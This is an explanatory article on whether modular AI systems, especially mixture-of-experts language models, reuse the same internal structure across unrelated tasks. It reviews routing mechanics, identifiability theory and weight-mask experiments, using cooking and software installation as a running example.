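# Do Modular AI Systems Reuse the Same Structure Across Unrelated Tasks? The Evidence and How to Test It

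## What a module is, and what it would mean to reuse structure

A modular AI system is made of parts that it can use or leave out separately. The best-known examples are mixture-of-experts language models, which pass each word of a text through only a few of their many parallel sub-networks. *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) calls this design the dominant choice for scaling up language models.

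It is less clear what the parts learn. One part might handle cooking and another software. Or one part might work out the order in which things have to happen, both in a recipe and in a software installation. Such a part would solve a sub-problem (a computation that a task requires as one step) in domains, or areas of subject matter, that otherwise have little in common. Researchers still disagree about whether AI systems develop such parts or merely sort their inputs by topic, wording or format.

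*Modular Deep Learning* (Pfeiffer, Ruder, Vulić and colleagues, 2023), a survey of the field, uses "module" for any autonomous unit of computation. It distinguishes modules from the routing function, which selects the modules that run, and the aggregation function, which combines their outputs. The definition covers experts in mixture-of-experts models; adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that engineers add to a finished model to fit it to a new language or task; subnetworks, which are subsets of a network's weights that do a job by themselves; and functions stored in a code library. People sometimes fix the routing by hand, for instance by switching on a Guaraní adapter for Guaraní text. In mixture-of-experts models, the system learns the routing during training, so nobody knows in advance what each expert will do.

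### Inside a mixture-of-experts layer

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers called its hidden state. A stack of layers then updates the hidden state, one layer at a time. In an ordinary model, each layer contains one feed-forward network that processes every token. A mixture-of-experts layer has many such networks, called experts, and a small component called the router that picks a few of them for each token.

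Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026), in *What MoE Routing Controls*, give a compact version of the calculation. With $h$ for the token's hidden state, $W$ for the router's table of weights and $f_j$ for expert number $j$:

$$r = Wh, \qquad S = \text{the } k \text{ experts with the highest scores } r_j,$$

$$g_j = \frac{e^{r_j}}{\sum_{i \in S} e^{r_i}} \;\text{ for } j \in S, \qquad y = \sum_{j \in S} g_j\, f_j(h).$$

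The router multiplies the hidden state by its table to get one score per expert. Only the $k$ experts with the highest scores run. The third expression turns their scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the output $y$ is the weighted sum of their outputs.

Suppose there are three experts, $k$ is 2, and a hidden state has two numbers, (2, 1). The router's table has one row per expert: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 1). Multiplying the table by the hidden state gives scores of 2, 1 and −1, so experts 1 and 2 run, with weights of 0.73 and 0.27. If expert 1 returns (4, 0) and expert 2 returns (0, 2), the layer's output is about (2.92, 0.54). A token with the hidden state (1.8, 1.2) scores 1.8, 1.2 and −0.6 and goes to the same pair with slightly different weights. A token with the hidden state (−1, 2) scores −1, 2 and 3 and goes to experts 3 and 2.

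The router only does this multiplication, so tokens with similar hidden states must get similar scores and tend to reach the same experts, as Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026) point out in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*. But tokens with very different hidden states can also reach the same experts. In the toy example, a token at (6, 2) is far from (2, 1) and still goes to experts 1 and 2. Routing therefore depends on whatever the hidden states encode. The formula doesn't determine what that is, so it could be the topic, the grammar, or the computation the model needs next.

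Current models apply the same idea at a much larger scale. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, uses 16 of 896 experts at a time, according to its announcement (Kimi, 2026). Kimi's model card lists 104 billion of 2.8 trillion parameters as active, or under 4%. All but one of the model's 93 layers have experts, so the routers make 92 separate choices for every token. Each router maps 7,168 numbers to 896 scores, one per expert. Models also differ in how they choose experts. According to *GC-MoE K3* (2026), K3 adds a correction to each expert's score before picking the top 16, then computes the weights from the uncorrected scores. Athmaram and colleagues call the sequence of experts that process a token from layer to layer its expert path, and some regularities may appear only in the whole path.

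K3 also has two shared experts, which process every token without the router selecting them. According to *Rethinking Routing Exploration in Modern Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), shared experts are meant to capture features common to all inputs so that the routed experts can specialize.

The experts and the router learn together, mostly by predicting the next token. Designers usually add a load-balancing term that penalizes the model for sending most tokens to a few experts. Neither objective assigns a particular job or subject to any expert. The name "expert" is therefore not evidence that experts have distinct jobs, and if they do, that is a by-product of training.

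### Modular architecture and modular function

"Modular" can describe a network's structure or its function. Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, define structural modularity as the degree to which a network consists of discrete parts that are densely connected inside and sparsely connected to one another, and functional modularity as the degree to which those parts perform distinct, specialized functions. An engineer can see structural modularity in a network's design but has to run experiments on the trained system to establish functional modularity.

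Béna and Goodman tested whether structural modularity leads to functional specialization. Their network had two modules of 25 neurons each. Each module received its own image of a handwritten digit. To solve the overall task, it had to recognize that digit and learn from the other module little more than whether the other digit was odd or even. This setup favors a division of labor, yet specialization stayed weak even when no more than about one in nine of the possible connections between the modules was present, which in this design counts as high structural modularity. Specialization rose sharply only when the modules were almost disconnected from each other.

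A learned router can divide work badly among its modules. In *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022) trained modular systems on artificial data that followed a known set of rules. Each system had exactly as many modules as there were rules, so each module could have handled one rule. In one of their examples, however, one module was never used and another handled two rules.

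A network's functions can be modular even when its architecture is not. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, borrow a standard from neuroscience called double dissociation, in which damage in one place impairs function A and spares B, and damage in another place does the reverse. They trained recurrent networks on 11 cognitive tasks and examined two that share no computation, responding in the opposite direction to a stimulus and reporting which of two stimuli is stronger. In one type of network, disabling selected neurons produced no double dissociation (a score of 0.00 on their index). They then looked for directions in the network's activity, which are combinations of neurons that can include every neuron. Disabling those directions raised the score to 0.47, which shows that the two functions were separable at the level of these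 combinations.

In a mixture-of-experts model, a layer with 896 experts may contain far fewer distinct functions. The model might also do the same job in two domains with one mechanism that is spread over several experts or sits outside them, even if no single expert does that job in both. Finding no shared expert therefore doesn't show that the model reuses no structure.

### Four tasks and five explanations

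Two sub-problems can arise in both cooking and software installation. One is putting items in an order that respects prerequisites, and the other is adding up quantities and comparing the total with a limit.

To make a pizza, you rest the dough before rolling it, and you add the topping only after rolling the dough and cooking the sauce. To install a web application, you install an encryption library before the web server that needs it, and you install the application only after the server and a database driver. The two tasks have the same pattern of prerequisites, although they are described in different words. The two domains can also share an addition problem. Three cakes that need 300, 250 and 400 grams of flour require more than a 900-gram bag holds, and three packages of 300, 250 and 400 megabytes require more space than a disk with 900 megabytes free. These four tasks combine each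 domain (cooking and software installation) with each sub-problem (ordering steps and adding quantities).

Now imagine a modular system that does all four well. What might its modules have learned?

A modular system could have a cooking module and a software module, each handling whatever comes up in its domain, an arrangement called domain clustering. In the debate over how experts specialize, Herbst and colleagues list several studies that report experts for broad fields such as biology or coding. Designers can also encourage domain clustering through training. In *EMO*, Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) restricted all the tokens in a document to experts from one limited pool during training, and the resulting experts grouped by subjects such as math and code. In an otherwise identical model without that constraint, experts responded more to features such as prepositions and punctuation.

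That last observation points to clustering by words or format, in which modules respond to surface features of the input. *RouterInterp* (2026) describes an early study of Mixtral, a mixture-of-experts model, which found that every expert received tokens from nearly the same mix of sources in a large, varied collection of texts. The study concluded that routing followed syntax more than topic. Routing can depend on small differences in form. Athmaram and colleagues compared colons in a clock time, before a list and in Python code, and found that the three uses went to different experts in 26 of the 32 layers of the model they studied.

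A third possibility is a general core, a set of modules that nearly every input uses. Shared experts are a core that designers build in, but one may also form on its own. *The Illusion of Specialization* (2026) describes a "standing committee" of experts in two models, OLMoE and Qwen3-30B-A3B. Question marks and words such as "which", "suppose" and "the" went to the same few experts in every domain, while technical vocabulary was spread across many others. Cooking and software share structure if both use a core, but they share it with nearly every other domain too.

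The system might instead have duplicated structure, where one module orders cooking steps, another orders software packages, and each has separately learned the same computation. This happens in simple networks. In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) trained networks to add two separate pairs of numbers, and the networks used largely separate weights for the two additions.

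Finally, in structural reuse, one module does the ordering in both domains and a different module does the adding in both. Csordás and colleagues ask for different modules for different functions and the same module for the same function. The first requirement matters as much as the second, because without it a general core would also count as structural reuse.

The table shows what each explanation predicts. Within a row, tasks with the same letter use the same module. For illustration, the row for words or format has the ordering tasks written as bulleted lists and the adding tasks as tables.

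| Explanation | Cooking: order | Cooking: add | Software: order | Software: add | Tasks that get worse without module A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain clustering | A | A | B | B | Both cooking tasks |
| Clustering by words or format | A | B | A | B | Every task in list form |
| General core | A | A | A | A | All four |
| Duplicated structure | A | B | C | D | Ordering in cooking only |
| Structural reuse | A | B | A | B | Both ordering tasks |

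Two of the rows have the same letters. If tasks with the same sub-problem also share a layout, a system that sorts by layout can't be told apart from one that reuses structure. Rewriting the software-ordering task as a table would distinguish the two systems, because the one that sorts by layout would then send the task to module B, while the one that reuses structure would still send it to module A.

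The letters also don't show what a module computes. If structure were duplicated, we would expect four different modules for four tasks, but we would see the same pattern if the two ordering modules used entirely different methods. Distinguishing these cases requires comparing the modules' computations. A shared module isn't proof of reuse either. *RouterInterp* contrasts the idea that an expert covers one coherent domain with the idea that it covers a disjoint collection of tiny ones. If the second idea is closer to the truth, an expert might appear in both ordering tasks because it happens to perform two unrelated functions.

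Real systems are also likely to be mixtures. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) reports that experts serve several domains but receive more than their share of tokens from the domains whose specialized neurons they hold. Types of token that occur in every domain account for part of the overlap. This looks like some clustering by domain combined with some sorting by words.

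Herbst and colleagues reject both the broad-domain view and the token-level view. They describe experts as fine-grained task specialists, and their example is an expert that closes brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language. Closing brackets is a computation that could be reused elsewhere, but the example only shows the expert doing it in LaTeX. It would be reuse if the same expert also closed brackets in Python, and duplication if a second expert had learned to do so separately.

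### Why the answer matters

The most direct benefit of reuse is that a system needs less data. If one module does all the ordering, it trains on every recipe and every installation guide, whereas duplicate modules would each train only on their own domain. Csordás and colleagues point out that reuse also widens the range of inputs a module can handle. For example, suppose a network computes both a × b and (c + d) × e, where a, b, c and d are numbers up to 9. A shared multiplier trains on values of c + d as high as 18, while a multiplier used only for a × b would never receive a number above 9.

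Reusable parts can also be combined in new ways. Pfeiffer and colleagues give the example of parsing sentences in Guaraní, for which no annotated training data exist. Researchers can train one module on Guaraní text and another on parsing in other languages, then combine them to parse Guaraní, a task neither module was trained on. In the cooking and software example, a system that had learned both adding and ordering in recipes, but only adding in software, could order packages on its first attempt if its router selected the ordering module.

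Whether a model reuses structure affects how widely researchers can apply what they learn about its internals. Herbst and colleagues had a language model write short descriptions of hundreds of experts, because they consider a whole expert a more practical unit to interpret than a single neuron. If the model reuses structure, a description worked out in one domain holds in others, but if it duplicates structure, researchers have to find and check every copy.

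Reuse does not always help with the most practical matter, which is removing or exchanging modules. Wang, Bhagia and Min kept only the experts most relevant to a given subject and tested the reduced model on exam questions in that subject. With a quarter of the experts left, a standard model lost about 10 percentage points and EMO about 1. With an eighth left, the losses were 15 and 3. EMO loses less because its experts cluster by domain, so someone who needs a model for math can remove most of the other experts. In a system with structural reuse, removing a single subject would be harder. If the same module orders cooking steps and software packages, deleting it to remove cooking would also break software installation. But an engineer who finds a mistake in how the system orders things could fix it once for every domain.

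## Theory: when learning can recover shared modules

A system can perform well on ordering tasks in both cooking and software whether it learned one ordering module for both or a separate one for each. Theorists have therefore asked which training tasks guarantee that every learner that fits them perfectly contains the modules that generated the tasks. Such modules are called identifiable.

### Tasks built from a fixed set of modules

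*Discovering Modular Solutions that Generalize Compositionally* (Schug, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2023) studies a teacher neural network that generates tasks and a student network that learns to imitate it. The researchers built the teacher, so they knew its modules exactly.

The teacher has $M$ modules, each of which is a table of weights, and a task uses at most $K$ of them. A list of $M$ numbers, the task's code $z$, gives the strength of each module, with zero for a module that the task doesn't use. The teacher adds up its modules in these proportions to get the weights of a small network, and that network turns inputs into outputs:

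$$W(z) = \sum_{m=1}^{M} z_m \Theta_m, \qquad f(x; z) = a^\top \psi\big(W(z)\,x\big).$$

Here $\Theta_m$ is module $m$, $x$ is the input, and $a$ is a list of output weights that all tasks share. The function $\psi$ is nonlinear, and a common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Each row of $W(z)$ holds the weights of one hidden neuron.

The student has the same form as the teacher but starts with random modules. For each task, it receives the teacher's inputs and outputs but not the code $z$, and searches for its own code that fits these examples. It adjusts its modules over many tasks.

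Schug and colleagues proved that a student that perfectly matches the teacher on every training task can also match it on any new combination of modules, under three main conditions. First, every module must occur in at least one training task. Second, the training combinations must be connected, meaning that any two can be joined by a chain in which each combination shares a module with the next. Third, the student must have as many modules and hidden neurons as the teacher. The proof also requires unlimited examples of each task, at least as many input dimensions as modules, and tasks that vary the strengths of their modules instead of only switching them on and off.

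These conditions require few tasks. With 20 modules, 19 pairs are enough to join all the modules in a chain, and the theorem requires only three randomly drawn tasks per pair, or 57 in total. By comparison, 20 modules allow 190 pairs and more than a million combinations of all sizes.

The theorem guarantees only that a correct code exists for a new task. The student still has to find that code from examples of the task. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a router, which gets no such examples, would pick the right modules in an unfamiliar domain.

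### A case with three modules

A small example shows why the combinations have to be connected. A teacher has three modules and two hidden neurons. For one input, module 1 sends a signal of 2 to the first neuron and −1 to the second, module 2 sends 1 and −2, and module 3 sends 3 and −4. Each neuron adds up the signals from the active modules and replaces a negative total with zero. The output is the sum of the two neurons' values.

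Now suppose a student is identical except that the neurons in its module 3 are reversed, so that module sends −4 to the first and 3 to the second.

| Active modules | Teacher's output | Student's output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 and 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 and 3 | 4 | 1 |
| 1 and 3 | 5 | 2 |

If the training tasks use one module each, the student learns every module correctly and makes no errors on them, but it still can't combine modules 1 and 3. More single-module data would not help, because the order of the neurons makes no difference when a module works alone.

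Training on two pairs of modules, 1 with 2 and 2 with 3, solves the problem. The reversed student gets 1 instead of 4 on the second pair, so it doesn't fit the training data. To fit both pairs, a student has to align module 1 with module 2 and module 2 with module 3. This also aligns modules 1 and 3, so the student gives the correct answer of 5 for that pair without having trained on it.

A larger student can fit the training tasks in the wrong way even when those tasks are connected. Schug and colleagues give an example where the teacher has one hidden neuron and three modules with weights $A$, $B$ and $C$. The student has three neurons. The first contains $A$ and $B$, the second contains $B$ and $C$, and the third contains only $B$ and has its output subtracted. When modules 1 and 2 are active, the first neuron gives the right answer and the other two cancel out. When modules 2 and 3 are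 active, the second neuron gives the right answer and the other two cancel out. But if all three modules are active and send signals of 2, −1 and 2, the teacher returns 3 and the student returns 2. The student has in effect learned a separate solution for each training pair, each with its own copy of $B$, which is a small case of duplicated structure.

### Recovery up to a linear transformation

If a student meets all the conditions, the theorem guarantees only that its modules match the teacher's up to a linear transformation. Each student module can be a mixture of teacher modules, as long as the mixing can be undone. The student's code for a task is $\hat z = Fz$, where $z$ is the teacher's code and $F$ is an invertible matrix that is the same for all tasks. The student's hidden neurons may also be in a different order.

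Suppose the teacher has an ordering module and an adding module. The student could have one module equal to their sum and another equal to ordering minus adding. It would add half of each module to do pure ordering, and use only the first module for a task that needs ordering and adding equally. It would solve every combination, yet neither module would be an ordering module, and ablating either would harm both pure ordering and pure adding.

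A system can therefore recover the shared structure completely without showing structural reuse. Researchers who look at one module at a time would miss that structure, just as Saha and colleagues' tests of single neurons did. Separating the modules may require an additional constraint. Schug and colleagues point to related work by Lachapelle and colleagues, who recovered individual features by penalizing solutions that use many features at once.

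### When a shortcut gives the same answer

Schug and colleagues describe what a perfect learner must contain but can't guarantee that training will produce one. *On the Specialization of Neural Modules* (Jarvis, Klein and colleagues, 2023) examines the training process. It uses deep linear networks, which have several layers but no nonlinear step between them, because equations can describe their behavior at every moment of training.

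One of the datasets contains eight objects that differ in size, shape and color, with two options for each. The input gives these three features and a position code unique to each object. The network has to output a series of turns that depends on the features, plus a memorized behavior different for each object. It can work out the turns from the features, memorize them using the position code, or do some of both. All three strategies work for the objects in the training set, but only the first works for new objects.

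Jarvis and colleagues call a solution systematic if it learns the simpler part of the problem separately from the rest. They measure simplicity by rank, which here is the number of independent examples that determine the answer. The link from features to turns has rank 3, while the whole dataset has rank 8. A module that learned only that link could work it out from three random objects 57% of the time, from four 91% of the time, and from five every time. A network that treats the dataset as one problem needs all eight objects.

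An ordinary, undivided network never learned the systematic solution on any dataset of this type. A linear network learns patterns of correlation between its inputs and outputs, and because the features and the position codes both correlate with the turns, it learns to use them together. After training on all the objects, the share of the answer that comes from the features works out from their equations as

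$$\frac{2^{n}}{2^{n} + k r^2},$$

where $n$ is the number of features, $k$ the number of position codes and $r$ their strength. With three features and one position code of strength 2, the share is two-thirds. A new object has a position code that the network never trained on, so part of the answer is missing.

Dividing the network into modules produced the systematic solution only when the division separated both the inputs and the outputs, so that each module received only what belonged to its part of the problem. Giving the two kinds of output separate hidden layers was not enough, because the layers that produced the turns still received the position codes. The researchers made the division by hand, so their result doesn't show that a network can find it on its own.

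The definition of success is strict because any use of the position code counts as failure. With ten features instead of three, the same formula gives the features a share of 99.6%, so the network would hardly depend on position but would still fail. The result is most worrying when a shortcut is strong and examples are few. Still, Jarvis and colleagues found similar interference in a nonlinear network that read three-digit numbers from images.

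In the cooking and software example, domain vocabulary could have the same role as the position code. If the words in a recipe are enough to predict the order of the steps, training does little to keep the network's ordering method independent of those words.

### How much data the right modules save

When the modules do fit the task, the savings can be large. Boopathy, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Neural Network Scaling Laws with Modularity*, calculated how many training examples a network needs as the number of input dimensions, $m$, grows. In their model, an undivided network needs exponentially more. They then considered tasks of the form

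$$y(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{k}} \sum_{j=1}^{k} y_j\big(U_j^\top x\big),$$

in which each of $k$ modules receives only a few numbers, which $U_j$ extracts from the full input. If the network has the same form as the task, and more training data than parameters, the number of examples it needs for a given accuracy doesn't depend on $m$.

Suppose a task has six inputs, each with ten possible values. Trying every combination takes a million examples. If the answer is a sum of six functions that each depend on one input, about ten values per function could be enough.

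The theorem supports the argument that reuse saves data, but only indirectly. All its modules belong to a single task and run on every input, so it doesn't cover two domains that share one module. It also assumes that the network already has the right form. With ordinary training on a test function made of sine waves, modular networks did worse than non-modular ones. They did better only after Boopathy and colleagues added a step before training that chose which part of the input each module would receive.

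### Identifying skills in written reasoning

*From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (Kong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea of identifiability to the step-by-step solutions that language models write. It assumes that hidden choices generate each solution. Some choices select a skill, such as substituting one expression into another, and others select a routing mechanism, which determines which earlier results the next step uses. This routing is part of the reasoning and is different from the router in a mixture-of-experts layer. A learner sees only the problem and the written steps.

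Their first theorem compares two models of this kind that produce the same written solutions with the same probabilities. If both satisfy eight conditions, they must contain the same hidden choices, though the options may have different names. This result is stronger than recovery up to a linear transformation, which could mix the choices together.

The theorem's conditions are demanding. Each choice must have visible consequences that distinguish it from the alternatives. For example, someone solving 2(x + 3) = 14 might write x + 3 = 7 or 2x + 6 = 14, and either line shows which method they chose. Each choice also needs a clue in the text that depends on it and on no other choice. Other conditions exclude redundant copies of a choice and separate versions of the same option for different contexts. The theorem therefore might not apply to a model that had learned ordering once for recipes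 and again for software, so it can't be used to show that training avoids such duplication. It also concerns the probabilities of written solutions, so it doesn't establish where in a network a skill is located.

The second theorem guarantees that known modules will fit together in a new problem if training included an example of every local connection the problem needs. Kong and colleagues call such an example a local witness. The guarantee does not hold if the problem connects two modules at a point where they were never connected in training.

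This is stricter than the condition in Schug and colleagues' theorem, where modules 1 and 3 could be combined because each had been combined with module 2. Modules in that theorem always combine by addition, so an indirect connection is enough to make them compatible. In reasoning, one step has to produce something the next can use, and whether two steps fit together may not follow from how each fits with a third. Both theorems can be true because they describe different ways of combining modules.

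The training method affects which connections a model encounters. In supervised fine-tuning, a model imitates worked solutions. If these always use a skill in the same context, adding more of them can't separate the skill from the context. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems and gets a reward for correct answers. It can learn a step that the worked solutions lack if it sometimes tries the step and the step helps. Suppose a step appears in 10% of attempts, and attempts succeed 60% of the time with it and 20% without it. The step then appears in 25% of successful attempts, and training on rewards makes it more common. In experiments with string puzzles, reinforcement learning on combined problems raised accuracy on longer, unseen combinations from 4.8% to 42.6%, compared with 14.8% for practice on isolated skills.

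### How well real systems meet the assumptions

No one knows how many distinct sub-problems language involves, so designers can't match the number of modules to it. A layer with hundreds of experts may have far too many or too few. In Schug and colleagues' tests, a student network slightly larger than its teacher learned better than one of the same size. But when tasks switched modules on and off, recovery got worse once the student had more than eight times the teacher's hidden neurons and twice its modules. The extra size did no apparent harm when tasks varied the modules' strengths continuously. A large model therefore has room for duplicate modules, but theory doesn't show that it will form them.

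Real models also combine their modules differently. Schug and colleagues' networks add up the modules' weights before applying the nonlinear function, whereas a mixture-of-experts layer runs each expert separately and adds up the outputs. The problem with reversed neurons can't arise in the same way in a mixture-of-experts layer, because its experts don't share neurons. A similar problem could arise between layers if an expert's output is in a form that a later expert hasn't learned to use. Boopathy and colleagues' modular networks also add up outputs, but they have no router that picks different modules for different inputs.

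Jarvis and colleagues also use entirely linear networks, and Boopathy and colleagues treat a network's output as a linear function of its parameters. These simplifications make exact formulas possible, but the formulas may not carry over to a language model. Some evidence suggests that an exact match between the student's and teacher's architectures matters less. Schug and colleagues also trained students that, unlike the teacher, generated their weights nonlinearly, and the researchers could still read off the teacher's task codes with a linear formula.

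The assumption of a perfect fit is probably the least realistic. Schug and colleagues say they can't guarantee that gradient descent, the usual training method, will find the modular solution even when it is the best one available. The badly divided system that Mittal and colleagues describe is an example of what can happen instead. Generalization is perfect in theory, but students in Schug and colleagues' experiments became less accurate when a task combined more modules than any training task had.

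Coverage is harder to judge. A large collection of text probably links most domains through some chain of shared sub-problems, since people count, compare and order things in nearly every subject. It is much less likely to contain every local connection that Kong and colleagues' theorem requires.

### Domains that never share a training combination

Suppose there are four true modules: cooking knowledge, software knowledge, ordering and adding. Each task needs one kind of knowledge and one sub-problem. A student trains on ordering in cooking, adding in cooking, and adding in software. These combinations are connected because the first two share cooking knowledge and the last two share adding. If the other conditions hold, Schug and colleagues' theorem implies that the student can also put software packages in order, even though no training task involves both cooking and software.

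If the student trains only on ordering in cooking and adding in software, the two combinations have nothing in common. It could learn both perfectly and still fail to order packages, and more examples of the same two tasks wouldn't necessarily help. Many solutions fit the training data equally well. The student may happen to find one whose modules work together, but the data don't favor it.

Training on ordering in both domains would connect them, but a student with a spare module could still learn ordering twice. Both copies would fit the data, so the training error would be no higher than with a single shared module. A shared sub-problem is therefore not enough to predict reuse. Limited capacity can favor reuse, as can training tasks that require several combinations of the parts.

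Sometimes adding one kind of task is enough to connect two groups of modules. Schug and colleagues describe a student that trains on tasks combining modules 1 and 2, 2 and 3, 4 and 5, and 5 and 6. It has encountered every module but can't be expected to combine modules 1 and 6. Adding tasks that combine modules 3 and 4 connects the two groups and makes every combination possible. Under Kong and colleagues' stricter condition, that link might not be enough, because if modules 1 and 6 have to connect directly, training must include an example of that connection.

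## Controlled experiments: networks trained on tasks with known shared parts

The theorems describe which tasks make shared modules recoverable, but not what networks learn from those tasks under ordinary training. To find out, researchers build tasks from known parts, train a small network on them, and check whether it uses the same weights each time a part recurs.

Csordás and colleagues ran the most direct test of this kind, using networks with no built-in modules. Their method finds the weights a network needs for one part of a problem.

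### Weight masks

Two computations can pass through the same neurons and still use different weights, so Csordás and colleagues examine individual weights. They use a weight mask, a list of ones and zeros that keeps some of a network's weights and sets the rest to zero.

They first train a network on the whole problem until it makes almost no errors, then freeze its weights. Next they choose one part of the problem, such as one of two additions, and train a mask on examples of that part alone. Each weight $w_i$ gets an adjustable number $l_i$, which sets the probability of keeping it:

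$$w_i' = b_i w_i, \qquad b_i \in \{0, 1\}, \qquad P(b_i = 1) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-l_i}}.$$

Every weight starts with a 90% chance of staying. Training then minimizes

$$L_{\text{part}} + \alpha \sum_i l_i,$$

where $L_{\text{part}}$ is the error on the chosen part and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. The sum pushes every weight toward removal, so a weight survives only if losing it would increase the error. The final mask keeps the weights whose probability is above one half. Because it can only keep or delete weights, and not rescale them, it has limited scope to create an ability that the network lacked.

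Setting $\alpha$ too low exaggerates sharing because the mask keeps weights that the part doesn't need, while setting it too high deletes weights that the part does need. Csordás and colleagues trained masks on the full problem with increasing values of $\alpha$ until accuracy began to fall, then reduced $\alpha$ slightly. In a check on image classifiers, two masks trained for the same job overlapped by 93% on average.

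Comparing the masks for each part shows how many weights the parts share. Researchers can also invert a mask, which deletes exactly the weights that one part needs, and test what the network can still do. Suppose one operation needs weights 1, 2 and 3, and another needs weights 3, 4 and 5, so they share one of the five weights they use. Deleting weights 1, 2 and 3 disables the first operation and may also disable the second, which needs weight 3. If an operation still works after another operation's weights are deleted, that is strong evidence that the two use separate weights, but if it fails, they may share only a few.

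### A network that learned addition twice

In the double-addition task, a network receives four two-digit numbers, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, and must output the last two digits of *a* + *b* and of *c* + *d*. For example, 67 + 58 gives 25. Each pair has its own input and output neurons. Both pairs use the same operation and the same range of numbers, so a single adding module could do both sums.

Csordás and colleagues tested a feedforward network, which passes its input through a series of layers once, and an LSTM, a recurrent network that works over several time steps. A feedforward network can't use one module for two pairs at once, so they gave it one pair at a time. The LSTM received both pairs together in one version and in sequence in another.

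Every network solved the full task. The table shows the accuracy on each sum after the researchers removed the weights that one sum needs. Guessing gives 1%. For the last two columns, they removed those weights only from the hidden layers. This is a fairer test of reuse, because each sum has its own input and output neurons, which makes some separation inevitable.

| Network | Removed weights | *a* + *b* | *c* + *d* | *a* + *b*, hidden layers only | *c* + *d*, hidden layers only |
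|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | Those for *a* + *b* | 20% | 94% | 7% | 62% |
| Feedforward | Those for *c* + *d* | 92% | 21% | 63% | 8% |
| LSTM, pairs together | Those for *a* + *b* | 2% | 100% | 16% | 97% |
| LSTM, pairs together | Those for *c* + *d* | 99% | 2% | 99% | 16% |
| LSTM, one pair at a time | Those for *a* + *b* | 4% | 96% | 25% | 94% |
| LSTM, one pair at a time | Those for *c* + *d* | 99% | 3% | 76% | 42% |

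Removing the weights for one sum made that sum fail but left the other mostly intact. Both would have failed if they had depended on one adding module, so the networks had learned addition twice. The two copies were not always completely separate. In the hidden layers of the feedforward network, removing the weights for one sum reduced accuracy on the other to 62% or 63%.

The method might be unable to detect sharing. To check, Csordás and colleagues copied the input and output weights of one pair to the other in a trained feedforward network, so that nothing reaching the hidden layers distinguished the pairs. The masks then showed almost complete sharing in the hidden layers. The check also shows that the same network can do both sums with one set of hidden weights, a solution that training had not found.

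In another test, the researchers removed the hidden weights for one sum but left all input and output weights in place, and accuracy on both sums stayed at around 90%. They suggest that the network contains several subnetworks that can each solve the problem, though they couldn't fully explain the behavior. Such redundancy complicates any ablation study, because a model may perform well without a module it normally uses.

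### Why the sums did not share weights

Csordás and colleagues compared these results with a task in which a network either adds or multiplies two numbers, depending on an extra input. Both operations use the same input and output neurons. Removing the weights for addition reduced accuracy on multiplication to 69% in the feedforward network and 6% in the LSTM. In the double-addition task, removing the weights for one sum had left accuracy on the other at 92% or more. Removing one operation's weights therefore did more damage to the other when the operations differed but shared inputs and outputs than when they were identical but had separate ones. The comparison is not quite even, because multiplication needed 3.8 times as many weights as addition. The researchers conclude that sharing depends more on where information enters and leaves the network than on what the network does with it.

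Their explanation is that routing is hard to learn. To use one adding module for both pairs, the network has to bring *c* and *d* to that module in the same form as *a* and *b*. An ordinary network has no separate mechanism for moving information, so the weights that move a number also transform it. The weights for the two pairs start with different random values, so the pairs reach the hidden layers in different forms. Training can then improve each sum separately without ever making the forms match.

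The researchers also found little sharing on permuted MNIST, a series of tasks in which a network recognizes handwritten digits with scrambled pixels. Each task scrambles the pixels differently, so a new first layer could undo the scrambling and all the later layers could be shared. The researchers trained a network on 11 scramblings in turn. After each one, they froze the weights in use, but they always let the network relearn its first layer. The network shared less than 20% of its weights while it had free capacity. Sharing rose once the free weights ran out, starting with the small final layer. It also rose when the researchers initialized each new mask, which selects the weights a task uses, to strongly favor weights already in use.

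Capacity and training incentives thus affect reuse, consistent with the theory. Csordás and colleagues also report that networks too small to fit their data well tend to share more weights, so they used large ones for the arithmetic. Their network for the addition and multiplication task had 2,000 neurons per layer, although one with 400 could have solved it.

There is also evidence that networks reuse structure spontaneously. *Compositional Meta-Learning Through Probabilistic Task Inference* (Bakermans, Tano and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier work by Yang and colleagues and by Driscoll and colleagues on recurrent networks trained on many cognitive tasks. The same subnetwork became active in every task that required accumulating evidence, and the networks learned a new task much faster if it relied on a pattern of activity they already had. Tasks of this type usually share inputs and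 outputs, so the finding is compatible with Csordás and colleagues' account.

Language models should fall somewhere in between. Recipes and installation guides share the same input and output vocabulary but use different words from it. The transformer, the design behind most language models, also applies the same weights to every token in a layer, which makes sharing easier. Csordás and colleagues point out that this only allows reuse within a layer. A transformer can use one multiplier twice in the same layer to compute *a* × *b* + *c* × *d*, but in *a* × *b* × *c* the second multiplication needs the result of the first, so it has to happen in a later layer with its own weights. A model that writes down the intermediate result avoids this, because it can run the same layer again on later tokens.

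### Separate weights for familiar combinations

On the SCAN benchmark, networks translate short commands into actions, so "jump twice" becomes two jumps. Earlier researchers showed that networks often failed at "jump twice" when their training included "jump" only on its own, even though it included other verbs in combinations such as "walk twice". One explanation is that the networks learned the rule for "twice", but the training data contained too little evidence that "jump" works like the other verbs.

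Csordás and colleagues ruled out that explanation by first training an LSTM and a transformer on commands of every kind. They then trained a mask over the weights using only examples of "jump" alone and combinations of other verbs, which together contain every rule needed for "jump twice". With only the weights the mask kept, accuracy on combinations with "jump" dropped sharply. Those weights should have been enough if the network had stored the rules as reusable parts.

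In the LSTM, the mask had deleted almost half of the final-layer weights that produce the jump action. On a milder reading than the one the researchers favor, the network could have had a shared mechanism for "twice" but separate output weights for jumping in different contexts. Losing those output weights would make it fail even if the shared mechanism was intact. The experiment shows that the complete solution includes weights for particular combinations, but it can't rule out some reuse within that solution.

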